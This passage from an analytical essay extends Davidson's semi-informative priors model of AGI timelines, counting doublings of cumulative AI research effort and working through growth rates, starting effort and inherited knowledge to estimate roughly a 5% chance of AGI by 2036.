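| s | φ = −1.5 | φ = 0 | φ = 0.8 |
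|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 23 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

At φ = −1.5, an error of 0.1 in s hardly matters, and doublings remain a good unit. At φ = 0.8, the same error means that the tenth doubling contains either 23 times as many trials as the first or about a twenty-third as many, depending on the direction of the error. Each doubling multiplies A by 32 at this value of φ, so even a small change in the chance per percentage step builds up quickly. The argument for doublings is therefore most robust in fields where research has strongly diminishing returns.

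φ must also stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues derive the returns to research without assuming that it does. They replace λ and φ with elasticities, the percentage changes in the rate of discovery that follow from a 1% rise in research effort or in A, and allow both to vary. Their version of λ/(1 − φ) equals the ratio of technology growth to effort growth only while technology grows at a steady rate. They consider this a reasonable benchmark for past algorithmic progress, which has been smooth, but don't expect it to hold if AI systems start to accelerate AI research. Past data might then be a poor guide to how much progress the next doubling will bring, even if φ remains below 1.

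## When doublings keep pace with the calendar

When the workforce grows by the same percentage every year, each doubling of cumulative research effort, R, takes the same amount of time. Counting doublings then gives the same forecast as counting calendar years.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers this year and has always grown by 11% a year. It had about 901 researchers last year and 812 the year before. All the years before this one add up to 9,091 researcher-years, so this year's work raises R by 11%. Next year, 1,110 researchers will add their work to a total of 10,091, raising R by another 11%.

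At this rate R doubles every 6.6 years, compared with every 16.5 years in a field that grows by 4.3% a year. Over 64 years, the faster-growing field completes 9.6 doublings and the slower one 3.9, but in both fields the doublings are evenly spaced. A forecaster can therefore count trials in years or doublings in either field, as long as the chance per trial is set for the chosen unit. For this reason Davidson describes his definition of a trial as a natural extension of the calendar year.

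The growth rate can take any value as long as it stays constant and has been constant for long enough that R grows at the same rate as the workforce. (Davidson's calculations assume that AI research had already reached this state by 1956.)

### When growth speeds up

In one year, L researchers add L researcher-years to cumulative research effort, R, so the growth rate of R is L/R. If the workforce starts growing faster, neither L nor R changes on the first day, so R keeps growing at its old rate at first. Its growth rate rises only as L becomes larger relative to R.

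Suppose the workforce has long grown at 11% a year and then switches to 25%. (These are continuous rates, meaning that new researchers arrive throughout the year.) With 1,000 researchers at the time of the switch, R is again 1,000/0.11, or 9,091. The next five years add

1,000 × (e^(0.25 × 5) − 1)/0.25 = 9,961 researcher-years.

This brings R to 19,052, about 2.1 times its original size, or 1.07 doublings. If R had grown at 25% from the start, it would have gone through 1.80 doublings.

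| Years after the switch | Growth rate of R | Doublings so far | Doublings if R had grown at 25% throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 18% | 1.07 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 23% | 2.57 | 3.61 |
| 20 | 25% | 6.04 | 7.21 |

R's growth rate eventually catches up with the workforce's, but the field never makes up the lost doublings. The shortfall approaches 1.18 doublings, the base-2 logarithm of 25/11. R equals about nine years of work by the current staff at 11% growth, but only four at 25%. For that ratio to fall from nine to four, the factor by which the workforce grows must be 2.27 times the factor by which R grows, a difference of 1.18 doublings.

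The lag follows a change in the workforce's growth rate, but a sudden change in its size affects R's growth immediately. If the number of researchers rises tenfold overnight, L/R also rises tenfold, and R grows ten times as fast.

### When growth stops

If the workforce stops growing, R keeps rising, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last. In the field with 1,000 researchers and 9,091 researcher-years behind it, the next three doublings would take about 9, 18 and 36 years. If each calendar year counts as a trial, trials continue at the same rate, but if each doubling counts as one, they become rarer.

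A plateau has a modest effect at first because the slowdown is gradual. After t years without growth, R is still rising by 1/(9.09 + t) a year, a rate that stays above 4.3% for about 14 years. A field that has grown quickly can therefore stop growing and still double its cumulative effort faster than a typical field for more than a decade.

Growth in the number of human researchers has to stop eventually. Davidson cites an estimate of 22,000 AI researchers and calculates that growth of 12.9% a year until 2100 would raise that number to 360 million, about 5% of the world's population when he wrote. He expects the number to level off by 2100, leaving aside any research that AI systems do.

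A plateau makes a large difference to long-range forecasts. In Davidson's case of 4.3% growth followed by a plateau after 150 years, the calendar-year and researcher-year models both give a 67% chance that AGI has not arrived when the plateau begins. After 20,000 years, that chance falls to 1.5% in the calendar-year model but only to 49% in the researcher-year model, because cumulative research effort doubles fewer than ten times in the extra years.

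If the workforce shrinks, the number of future doublings may be limited. Suppose the workforce grows at 11% a year until it reaches 1,000 researchers, then shrinks by 5% a year forever. All future work totals 1,000/0.05, or 20,000 researcher-years, so R can never rise above 29,091. That is 3.2 times its size when the decline began, or about 1.7 doublings. Someone who counts doublings would conclude that the field might stop progressing before it reaches AGI, while someone who counts calendar years would expect AGI to arrive eventually unless it is impossible.

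### Turning an annual chance into a chance per doubling

Davidson estimated the chance of AGI per year before he considered how many researchers the field had. To work in doublings of cumulative research effort, he needed a chance per doubling. He could have collected data on how many researcher-years other ambitious projects needed, but he converted his annual estimate instead.

The conversion makes the two ways of counting agree for a field that grows at the typical rate. He takes this to be 4.3% a year, the average growth rate of American research effort from 1930 to 2014. Faster growth raises the chances of AGI, and slower growth lowers them.

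With one virtual success and an annual starting chance of 1/300, the chance of no AGI in the first n years is 299/(299 + n). A doubling takes 16.5 years at 4.3% growth, so the first doubling has a 5.2% chance of reaching AGI. Davidson's figure of about 6% may leave out the failures along the way, since 16.5/300 is 5.5%, which rounds to 6%.

The same conversion works for smaller steps. At 4.3% growth, R grows by 1% about 4.2 times a year, so an annual chance of 1 in 300 becomes a chance of about 1 in 1,270 for the first 1% increase. At 11% growth, a year contains about 10.5 of these increases, each with the same initial chance of producing AGI.

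The same conversion gives the first doubling a 1.6% chance of reaching AGI under Davidson's low estimate of the starting chance, 1/1000 a year, and a 14% chance under the high estimate, 1/100 a year.

If growth is constant, the conversion makes the two forecasts agree in every year, because the chance of having reached AGI depends only on the number of trials completed. A field that completes trials twice as fast as a typical one has the same chance of reaching AGI in its first 30 years as the calendar model gives for 60 years.

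### A formula for the forecast

This relationship gives a simple formula for the forecast. Let k be the number of typical years' worth of trials that a field completes in one calendar year:

k = ln(1 + actual growth)/ln(1 + typical growth).

The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds. When actual growth is 11% and typical growth is 4.3%, k is 2.48, so each year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years.

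After T calendar years without success, the field has been through kT typical years. The chance of getting that far without AGI was 299/(299 + kT), and the chance of getting through another Δ years as well was 299/(299 + k(T + Δ)). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next Δ years fail, given that the first T years did. The chance that AGI arrives in those Δ years is therefore

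P = kΔ/(299 + k(T + Δ)).

For the period Davidson studied, T is 64 years (1956 to 2020) and Δ is 16. If AI grows at the typical rate, k is 1 and P is 16/379, or 4.2%, the same as his calendar-year forecast. At 11% annual growth, P is 8.0%, just above the 7.9% in his table. The formula also reproduces his figures of 3.2% for 3% annual growth and 11% for 21% annual growth.

Faster growth raises the forecast less than proportionally, because the formula applies the same growth rate to past and future. Raising k from 1 to 2.48 adds future trials, but it also adds past failures, which lower the estimated chance per trial, so the forecast less than doubles. However fast the field grows, P cannot exceed Δ/(T + Δ), which is 16/80, or 20%. Laplace's rule also gives 20% for this period, because after enough trials the forecast no longer depends on the starting chance.

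Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by k gives

P = Δ/(299/k + T + Δ).

This is the calendar-year formula with 299/k in place of 299. At 11% growth, 299/k is about 121, so counting doublings gives the same forecast as counting calendar years with a starting chance of about 1/122 a year. As long as growth stays constant, the rule for doublings changes only the annual starting chance.

All of this assumes one virtual success. With half a virtual success, Davidson's central forecast for researcher-years falls from 7.9% to 5.8%. This drop is larger than the one in his calendar-year forecast, which counts fewer past failures.

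When growth has not been constant, kT and kΔ no longer give the right number of trials, but one can count the doublings directly, with each counting as 16.5 typical years. Suppose a field has gone through 9.6 doublings without success, as it would in 64 years at 11% growth, and its workforce then starts growing at 25%. Its cumulative effort will double 1.07 times in the next five years, which gives a 3.7% chance of reaching AGI. Ignoring the lag between growth in the workforce and growth in cumulative effort would give 1.80 doublings and a 6.1% chance.

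For a plateau, the error goes the other way. If the same workforce had stopped growing in 2020, R would have become 2.76 times as large by 2036, a gain of about 1.5 doublings. The chance of AGI over those sixteen years would be about 5%, lower than the 8% for continued growth but above the calendar forecast of 4.2%. Setting actual growth to zero in the formula would make k zero and give no chance of AGI, which is wrong because a thousand people would still be working on it.

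Slower growth in the past has two opposing effects on the forecast. In Davidson's example, the workforce's growth rate rises from 11% to 16% a year in 2020. The field has then had fewer failures than if it had always grown at 16%, which raises its chances, but because of the lag it completes fewer trials by 2036. With a starting chance of 1/100 a year, the smaller number of failures matters more, and the forecast rises from about 15% to about 16%. At 1/300 the two effects nearly cancel, and the forecast of 9.7% falls by about a tenth of a percentage point. An error in estimating past growth therefore matters much less than an error in estimating future growth, at least for a period this short.

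### How typical is 4.3%?

The choice of 4.3% as a typical growth rate is harder to defend than the arithmetic that follows from it. The rate comes from Bloom and colleagues, who found that American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s. They based this figure on national investment in what the official accounts call intellectual property products, which are mostly research and development but also include software, books, music and films.

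Growth rates in individual fields vary widely. Research effort on cotton yields, including crop protection, grew by 1.3% a year between 1969 and 2009, while semiconductor research grew by 6.8% a year from 1971 to 2014. The number of publications on clinical trials for breast cancer, which Bloom and colleagues use as one measure of research effort on the disease, grew by 9.0% a year from 1975 to 2006. Using each of these as the typical rate, with AI research growing at 11% and an annual starting chance of 1/300, the formula gives the following:

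| Typical growth rate | Where it comes from | Chance for the first doubling | Chance of AGI, 2020–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | Cotton research | 15% | 14% |
| 4.3% | All US research | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| 6.8% | Semiconductor research | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| 8.6% | Davidson's conservative variant | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| 9.0% | Breast cancer trials | 2.6% | 4.9% |

A higher typical growth rate lowers the forecast because it makes AI's growth less unusual. At 8.6% growth, a field's effort doubles every 8.4 years. If the typical field grows this fast and has a 1/300 chance of success each year, each doubling must be less likely to succeed than if doubling took 16.5 years. At 8.6%, k falls to 1.26, so AI research gets through only about a quarter more trials than calendar years. If the typical rate were 11%, k would be 1 and the forecast would return to 4.2%.

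Davidson offers 4.3% as the rate at which AI research would have grown if it had remained a constant share of American research. He admits that the rate could arguably be higher. A national total depends mostly on its largest fields, so it could grow by 4.3% even if a few big fields grew by 1% and many small ones by 8%. He thinks small fields plausibly do grow faster.

This is a good reason to put the typical rate above 4.3%. Davidson says it would ideally be the average growth rate of the research efforts he used to arrive at 1/300. The cases he trusted most were attempts to build an ambitious new technology. Such efforts often start small, so a national total dominated by established fields probably understates how fast they grew. With a higher typical rate, the forecast for the central starting chance would be closer to 5% than to 8%.

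Uncertainty about the annual chance still matters more than uncertainty about the typical rate. Raising the typical rate from 4.3% to 8.6% lowers the forecast by a little over a third. With the typical rate held at 4.3%, reducing the annual chance from 1/100 to 1/1000 lowers the forecast from 13% to 3.3%.

The two choices aren't independent, however. Someone who arrived at 1/300 by thinking of unusually fast-growing projects, or who already expected AI research to grow quickly, has included some of the effect of growth in the annual figure, so applying the full factor of 2.48 would count that part twice. Davidson says he tried to avoid this, and suggests that anyone who has already allowed for rapid growth should give more weight to the calendar-year forecast.

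## How much research came before the first doubling

Nobody can count doublings from zero, because the first researcher-year contains infinitely many of them. Before cumulative research effort, R, reaches one researcher-year, it has to pass half a researcher-year, and before that a quarter, an eighth and so on. If every doubling had the same nonzero chance of producing AGI, AGI would have been certain to arrive as soon as research began.

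A forecaster therefore has to choose a starting effort, the value of R when the count begins. It can't be tiny, because the earliest work would then contain too many of the doublings. If the count starts after one person has worked for an hour, and a researcher-year is 2,000 hours, the rest of that person's first year contains 11 doublings. AI research went through only about 10.5 between the end of 1956 and the end of 2026, if its workforce grew by 11% a year.

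### Steady growth before 1956

Davidson's assumption of steady growth by 1956 avoids this problem because it implies that people had done a small amount of research before then. He regards this kind of assumption as standard in economics. Epoch AI likewise points out that AI technology didn't start from zero.

If a workforce of L researchers has always grown at a continuous rate g, its past work adds up to L/g, which is the starting effort R. Growth of 11% a year is a continuous rate of 10.4%, so if 10 people were working on AI in 1956, R was 10/0.104, or about 96 researcher-years. The next year's work raises R to 106, which is 0.15 of a doubling. If R had started at 1, the same work would have raised it to 11.5, which is about 3.5 doublings.

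Davidson uses the figure of 10 researchers only to estimate growth rates. One of his sources counts 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019. To reach that number from 10 in 1956, the workforce would have had to grow 13% a year. At 11% a year, 10 researchers would have grown to only about 7,200, and reaching 22,400 would have required starting with about 31.

The size of the early workforce doesn't affect the number of doublings. With 31 researchers, R would start at about 300 instead of 96, but every later value of R would also be 3.1 times as large. The number of doublings does depend on the growth rate, and at 13% a year R would double 12.3 times by the end of 2026.

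Taken literally, steady growth implies that there was one AI researcher in 1934 and a tenth of one in 1912. This is odd, but it has little effect on the count, because half of the 96 researcher-years fall in the last 6.6 years before the count begins. If nobody had worked on AI before 1951 and ten people had worked on it for the next six years, R would start at 60 rather than 96, which would add only 0.7 of a doubling.

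### The effect of a tenfold error

Making the starting effort ten times smaller adds 3.3 doublings to the count, because 2^3.3 is about 10, and making it ten times larger removes 3.3. The chance that the next doubling produces AGI changes much less. With one virtual success and a 5.2% chance for the first doubling, the next doubling has a 1/(19.2 + n) chance of producing AGI after n failed doublings. The table compares the results with Laplace's rule, which gives the first doubling a 50% chance.

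| Starting effort (researcher-years) | Doublings by the end of 2026 | Chance for the next doubling | The same under Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | 13.9 | 3.0% | 6% |
| 96 | 10.5 | 3.4% | 8% |
| 960 | 7.2 | 3.8% | 11% |

Laplace's rule is more sensitive to starting effort because its estimate depends almost entirely on the number of failures. A first-doubling chance of 5.2% already makes success unlikely, so three more or fewer failures change the estimate only a little. That first chance affects the estimate more than a tenfold error in starting effort does. Davidson's low estimate of 1.6% gives the next doubling a 1.4% chance of reaching AGI, and his high estimate of 14% gives it a 5.7% chance.

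His compute model also needs a starting point, for which he uses the amount of compute $1 would buy in 1956. Starting from $10 or $100 would raise his forecast for 2036 by only about one or two percentage points, because the largest training run has grown by more than 15 orders of magnitude since then. Cumulative research effort has grown only about 1,500-fold, or three orders of magnitude, so a tenfold error in its starting value would change the number of doublings by a much larger proportion.

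These comparisons keep the chance for the first doubling at 5.2%, but that figure also depends on the starting effort. It comes from a typical field that grows by 4.3% a year and has a 25% chance of success in its first century. That century contains 6.1 doublings if the field is already growing steadily when the count begins, but 13.9 if it starts with ten researchers and only one researcher-year of earlier work. With 13.9 doublings, each must have a lower chance of success for the total to stay at 25%, so the chance for the first falls to 2.3%.

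If AI research also started from one researcher-year, it would have gone through 17.1 doublings by the end of 2026, and the next doubling would have a 1.7% chance of producing AGI, half the 3.4% in the table. A very low starting effort therefore matters more when the forecaster also applies it to the typical field, because more of the probability then falls on the rapid doublings at the start, leaving less for later decades.

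### Earlier failures or a lower starting chance

Failures before 1956 affect the forecast in the same way as a lower chance of success at the start of 1956. Davidson illustrates this with two observers, each with one virtual success. One starts with a 1/10 chance of success and sees ten failures, while the other starts with 1/20 and sees none. Both now put the chance at 1/20, and their forecasts will never differ from then on. After ten more failures, for example, both would put it at 1/30.

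In the same way, reducing the starting effort from 96 researcher-years to 9.6 adds 3.3 early failures. Keeping 96 but lowering the chance for the first doubling from 5.2% to 4.4% gives identical forecasts from then on, so later failures cannot show which choice was right. Anyone unsure how much AI research took place before 1956 can therefore keep the starting effort fixed and include that uncertainty in the much larger uncertainty about the first-trial probability.

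With v virtual successes, each early failure adds 1/v to the denominator of the starting chance. In one note, Davidson multiplies the number of failures by v instead of dividing by it, which contradicts his update rule unless v is 1.

### Knowledge from other fields

The first AI researchers also used logic, statistics and electronics, which were mostly developed by people who weren't working on AI. The 96 researcher-years of early AI research don't include that work.

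The growth model can include it through the constant that appears when one adds up progress over time. Davidson adds it up from the infinitely distant past, when the technology level, A, was zero, so his constant is zero too. If the field instead inherits some knowledge, the equation becomes

A^(1 − φ)/(1 − φ) = δ(R + K),

and therefore A = k(R + K)^m. Here K is the number of AI researcher-years it would have taken to produce the inherited knowledge. Each doubling of R + K now raises A by the same percentage, while a doubling of R alone raises it by less.

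If equal percentage steps in A have equal chances of producing AGI, the chance per researcher-year is proportional to 1/(R + K). Suppose K is 10,000. As R rises from 96 to 1,000, this chance falls by only 8%, so every researcher-year in that range is almost equally likely to produce AGI. By the time R reaches 10,000, the chance has halved, and at 100,000 it is about an eleventh of its original value. Equal chances of AGI therefore come from roughly equal numbers of researcher-years at first, and gradually come closer to requiring equal percentage increases in R.

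| End of year | R | Doublings of R since 1956 | Doublings of R + K since 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 272 | 1.5 | 0.02 |
| 1986 | 2,200 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| 1996 | 6,200 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| 2006 | 17,700 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 2016 | 50,200 | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| 2026 | 142,600 | 10.5 | 3.9 |

R passes K in 2001. R + K doubles about once in the 44 years before 2001 and almost three times in the 25 years after.

Counting inherited knowledge helps answer the objection that AGI couldn't plausibly have arrived in the field's first few years. With no inherited knowledge and a 5.2% chance for the first doubling, the chance of AGI by the end of 1966 is 7.7%. With inherited knowledge of K = 10,000 and the same chance for the first doubling of R + K, it is about 0.1%. The chance is lower because a few dozen people could quickly double their own small body of work but could add very little to everything already known.

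K's effect on later forecasts depends on how one sets the chance per doubling. If the first doubling of R + K keeps its 5.2% chance, the next doubling of R after 2026 has a 4.1% chance of producing AGI, compared with 3.4% when K is zero. The chance is higher because the field has been through fewer failed doublings, and because R is now so much larger than K that doubling R nearly doubles the total.

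Davidson's method of setting the chance gives a much higher figure. Suppose the typical field also starts with ten researchers and 10,000 researcher-years of inherited knowledge. With growth of 4.3% a year, R + K doubles only 1.3 times in its first century. To keep the chance of success in that century at 25%, each doubling of R + K must be much more likely to succeed, which gives the next doubling of R in AI an 11% chance. If the typical field starts with 100 researchers, that chance falls to about 6%.

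When K is zero, the size of a field's workforce cancels out. It matters when the field inherits knowledge from elsewhere, because a large field adds to that knowledge faster than a small one. If K is 1 million and the typical field has ten researchers, the same calculation gives the next doubling of R in AI a chance of about 40%, close to the 43% from raw researcher-years because R is still far smaller than K.

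### Choosing a start date

Inherited knowledge raises the technology level without adding any failures. Moving the start date back does add failures, because the forecaster then counts earlier years as unsuccessful attempts. Davidson looks for the point before which a lack of AGI says very little about its chances afterwards, and tests four dates besides 1956. These are his forecasts for AGI by 2036 with calendar years as trials:

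| Start date | Reason for choosing it | Starting chance 1/300 | Starting chance 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable | 4.8% | 12% |
| 1956 | AI research became a field | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| 1945 | The first digital computer | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 5000 BC | People were already trying to automate their work | 0.22% | 0.22% |

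He uses "affordable" to mean that $1 billion would buy machines capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. That speed is his colleague Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of what it takes to match the brain.

Starting the count in 1945 instead of 1956 hardly matters, because it adds only eleven failures and the starting chance was already low. Forecasts that start the count in 5000 BC are very low because they treat a year in the Bronze Age as if it were as likely to produce AGI as a year in the twentieth century. Davidson corrects this by giving earlier years less weight, based on world population, world economic growth or growth in French income per person. The average year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one trial.

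The seven thousand years before 1956 then contain between 139 and 220 trials, and a starting chance of 1/300 gives a forecast of about 3%. Even Laplace's starting chance of one half gives only 5% to 7%. Counting these early trials again has the same effect as lowering the starting chance in 1956. For example, a chance of 1/100 in 5000 BC becomes 1/239 in 1956 after 139 failures.

A late start makes more difference when trials are percentage increases in R, because it removes more failed trials. R doubled 6.6 times between 1956 and 2000 at 11% growth. Starting in 2000 instead of 1956 leaves out those failures and raises Davidson's central forecast for 2036 from 8% to 10%. His high forecast, which uses 16% growth and a starting chance of 1/100 a year, rises from 15% to 25%. He gives the 2000 start a 15% weight in his central estimate and an 80% weight in his high one.

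Starting the count in 2000 excludes earlier failures, but the research done before then still counts. Ten researchers growing in number by 11% a year would have become about 990 by 2000 and done some 9,500 researcher-years of work. A forecaster who also restarted R from a small number would bring back the burst of doublings that the steady-growth assumption avoids.

Davidson expects very early start dates to have only a moderate effect on this version of the forecast, because there were no AI researchers or digital computers before 1940, so each year had very few trials. But a small amount of research can still contain many doublings. If cumulative research was one researcher-year in 1650 and 96 in 1956, it doubled 6.6 times, as many times as from 1956 to 2000. Counting those doublings as failures lowers the central forecast for 2036 from 8.0% to 6.6%. Starting from a single hour of work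 instead adds another 11 failures and lowers the forecast to 5.0%. The effect is moderate, as Davidson expects, but mainly because the starting chance is already low.

### Which earlier research counts

A forecaster who extends the count to earlier fields has to ask whether their work helped AI research and whether it could have produced AGI. A statistician in 1900 had no prospect of building AGI but may have discovered something that AI researchers later used. That work belongs in K but doesn't count as a failed attempt. Someone trying to build a thinking machine in the late 1940s might have both contributed knowledge and made a failed attempt.

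If the 10,000 researcher-years were only inherited knowledge, and the first doubling of R + K is given a 5.2% chance of producing AGI, the next doubling of R after 2026 has a 4.1% chance. If they were also failed attempts, counting them from the first researcher-year adds 13.3 failed doublings and lowers the chance to 2.6%.

The number of people in the earlier fields is a poor guide to K. Most work in mathematics and electronics is irrelevant to AI. But a few results, such as the design of the digital computer, might have taken AI researchers a very long time to reach on their own. No one has measured K, and 10,000 is only an example.

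K has probably grown since 1956, because AI researchers have kept using new mathematics and better electronics. Suppose K started at 10,000 and grew by 4.3% a year, like American research as a whole. By the end of 2026 it would be about 190,000, still larger than R, and R + K would be growing by about 7% a year instead of 11%. Faster growth in the AI workforce would then raise the forecast by less than it would if only AI researchers were counted, because more than half of the total would come from other fields.

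## What the rule implies for the 2030s

If the research workforce has grown steadily by 11% a year since 1956, cumulative research effort, R, will have doubled about 10.5 times by the end of 2026 and will equal about 9.6 years of work by the researchers active then. How many more times R doubles depends on how fast the workforce grows after 2026. The figures below count only human researchers.

### Measuring the workforce

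Davidson found no source that directly reported growth in the number of AI researchers, so he collected several indirect measures. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts all AI publications. The 2019 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counts peer-reviewed papers. Other sources count researchers. One found 22,400 people who had published AI research in 2019, and a 2017 study by the technology company Tencent put the world total at 200,000.

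| What the measure counts | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications (OECD) | Ten years to 2019 | 3% |
| AI publications (OECD) | 1980–2019 | 9% |
| Peer-reviewed AI papers (AI Index) | Twenty years | 11.4% |
| People publishing AI research | 1956–2019 | 13% |
| Researchers worldwide (Tencent) | 1956–2017 | 17% |
| People publishing AI research | 2018–2019 | 19% |
| Attendance at the largest conferences | 2011–2018 | 21% |

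The 13% and 17% figures are less reliable than they look, because each depends on a single headcount and the assumption that ten people worked on AI in 1956. If there were a hundred, the rates would be about 9% and 13%. Conference attendance includes recruiters and students as well as active researchers, and it can rise because a subject has become fashionable.

Davidson prefers the count of peer-reviewed papers, which rose more than eightfold in twenty years. But this count tracks the number of researchers only if each one's output stays the same. In an unpublished article, Toby Ord, a philosopher who has also applied Laplace's rule to AI, estimated that growth in the number of researchers was between 3% and 12% a year. Davidson's 11% is near the top of that range.

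All these measures stop by 2019, before the surge of investment that followed ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI publications were still growing in 2025, but the number of notable new models fell from 98 to 95. Companies made more than 90% of these models and now disclose less about how they build their most capable systems. Paper counts may therefore miss a growing share of the research most relevant to AGI. They could also overstate research effort, because AI writing tools make it easier for the same number of people to produce more papers.

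Software is an even less direct measure of research effort, because one person can start many projects and many projects only apply existing methods. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a summary of the same findings, shows AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub rising from almost none in 2011 to 5.6 million in 2025. Uploads to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, have tripled since 2023.

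Counts of named people come closer to measuring the research effort that the rule is based on. According to ThePrint (2026), the talent analytics firm Zeki gave the AI Index a ranking of countries by total number of AI authors and inventors. This count includes people who patent their work instead of publishing it, but leaves out company researchers who do neither.

The fastest growth is in staff at the leading AI companies, which Cunningham and colleagues put at two- to threefold a year. The whole field can't be growing that fast, since many of these people already worked on AI elsewhere. If the companies employed 5% of all AI researchers and doubled their staff, the total workforce would grow by 5% if all the hires were new to the field, and not at all if they all came from universities and rival firms.

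The historical measures support growth rates of 3% to 21% a year for the whole field, with 11% still a reasonable central value. Growth since 2022 could well have been faster, so the forecasts below also include 25% and 40%. Those two rates are assumptions about how fast the field might grow in a boom and are not based on any measurement of the worldwide workforce.

### How long fast growth could last

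If 22,400 people were doing AI research in 2019 and their number has grown by 11% a year since, there would be about 46,500 by the end of 2026. Ten more years of growth would bring the number to 132,000 at 11% a year, 433,000 at 25%, or 1.3 million at 40%.

The first difficulty is the number of newcomers needed each year. At 11% growth, the field would need to add about 13,000 people in 2036. At 25% it would need to add 87,000, and at 40% it would need to add 384,000, more than eight times the workforce of 2026. Starting from Tencent's broader count, 40% growth would produce nearly 15 million AI researchers by 2036.

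Training new researchers also takes time. If a doctorate takes five years, the people who will finish one by the end of 2031 have already started. Very fast growth before then would have to come mainly from people who already have related skills, such as software engineers, physicists and statisticians. They can change fields quickly, but their number is limited and other employers want them too.

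The count is also less reliable when researchers switch fields. A physicist who moves into AI adds a full researcher-year to R in the first year, even if they spend much of it learning the subject. Davidson says the growth rate should ideally control for researchers' quality, but none of his sources does.

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year, according to Stanford HAI. This limits hiring by American laboratories, but it doesn't show that the world has fewer researchers. Someone who stays in India or China and works on AI there adds as much to R as someone who moves to California.

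Population becomes a constraint much later. Even if the AI research workforce grew 40% a year, it would equal only about 1% of today's world population by 2049. For the ten years to 2036, the supply of trained people and the money to employ them limit growth much more.

### The chances of AGI by 2036 and 2040

With one virtual success, a 5.2% chance for the first doubling and 10.5 failed doublings, the chance that AGI arrives within the next d doublings is

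P = d/(28.7 + d).

The table assumes 11% growth until the end of 2026 and the stated rate afterwards. It allows for the delay before faster workforce growth shows up fully in R. The starting chances are annual, as in Davidson's calendar-year model.

| Workforce growth after 2026 | Doublings of R by end of 2036 | By 2036, starting chance 1/1000 | By 2036, starting chance 1/300 | By 2036, starting chance 1/100 | By 2040, starting chance 1/300 |
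|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.4% | 3.5% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| 3% | 1.1 | 1.6% | 3.8% | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| 11% | 1.5 | 2.1% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 6.8% |
| 21% | 2.0 | 2.8% | 6.7% | 11% | 9.6% |
| 25% | 2.3 | 3.1% | 7.4% | 12% | 11% |
| 40% | 3.3 | 4.4% | 10% | 17% | 15% |

The central forecast is therefore a 5% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and about a 7% chance by the end of 2040. Across the range of growth that Davidson found, the chance by 2036 varies only from 3.8% to 6.7%.

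Raising the research workforce's annual growth from 11% to 40%, almost a fourfold increase, only about doubles the chance of AGI by 2036. The faster-growing workforce would be about ten times as large as the slower one by then, but most of its extra researchers would arrive late in the decade, so it would do only 4.7 times as much research over the ten years. Adding that work to everything done before 2026 gives 2.2 times as many doublings of cumulative research. Each extra doubling also has a slightly lower estimated chance of success, because it comes after more failures.

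The starting chance has a larger effect. At 11% growth, increasing it from 1/1000 to 1/100 a year raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 2.1% to 8.3%. Studying how long other ambitious research projects took would therefore improve this forecast more than an exact count of AI researchers would.

Several of Davidson's more cautious settings lower the central estimate of 5% by similar amounts. Using half a virtual success reduces it to 3.6%, as does assigning an initial 20% probability that AGI is impossible. Assuming a typical field's growth rate is 8.6% instead of 4.3% reduces it to 3.2%.

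A workforce boom would raise the chance of AGI even if it didn't last the whole decade. If the workforce grew by 40% a year for five years and then returned to 11%, the chance by 2036 would be 8.3%. If it stopped growing after the five years, the chance would still be 7.6%, because the larger workforce would keep adding to R. Limits on training and hiring therefore lower the high forecast less than one might expect.

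The assumption of 11% growth until 2026 also matters. If the workforce actually grew by 25% a year from the end of 2020, the field would have been through slightly more failed doublings, 10.8 instead of 10.5. But R would equal only 5.8 years of work by the current staff instead of 9.6, so they could double it sooner. The chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 6.5% even if growth fell back to 11% after 2026, and 9.1% if growth continued at 25%.

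Low growth from now on implies a higher chance of AGI than low growth all along. If workforce growth slows from 11% to 3% a year after 2026, the chance by 2036 is 3.8%, because the field still has a large staff relative to its past work. If the workforce had grown by only 3% a year since 1956, the chance would be 2.0%. Anyone who takes the OECD's recent 3% as the true rate therefore has to decide how far back it applies.

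### Why the forecast has fallen since 2021

In 2021, Davidson's central forecast for researcher-years gave an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. With the same inputs, the chance is now 5%. It fell because six more years have passed without AGI, which leaves less time before the end of 2036 and adds to the number of failures.

The forecast drops almost entirely because less time remains. At 11% growth, R would double about 2.4 times between the end of 2020 and the end of 2036, but only 1.5 of those doublings are left. If the forecaster ignored the new failures and kept the 2020 estimate of the chance per doubling, the forecast would fall from 8.0% to 5.1%. Counting the failures lowers it to 5.0%.

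Under the rule, the chance of AGI within the next sixteen years was 8.0% in 2020. At the end of 2026, the chance within the next sixteen years, to 2042, is 7.7%. The years without AGI since 2020 have barely changed the rule's estimate of how hard AGI is. The chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen by more than a third mostly because less time remains until then.

Davidson found a larger drop, from 8.0% to 4.6%, when he assumed no AGI by 2025 and combined researcher-years with calendar years and compute. For researcher-years alone, the same assumption gives 5.5%. The combined estimate falls further, at least partly because each failure to develop AGI also shifts weight towards models that give later dates for AGI and towards AGI being impossible.

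### Comparison with forecasts based on capabilities

Most current forecasts are based on what AI systems can do, and many give AGI a far higher chance than the rule does. In July 2026, the median date for the first general AI system was October 2032 on Metaculus, a website that combines people's predictions, with about 1,900 people forecasting. With 11% workforce growth, the rule gives AGI only about a 3% chance by October 2032. The Metaculus median for a weaker system, which the site calls "weakly general AI", was August 2028.

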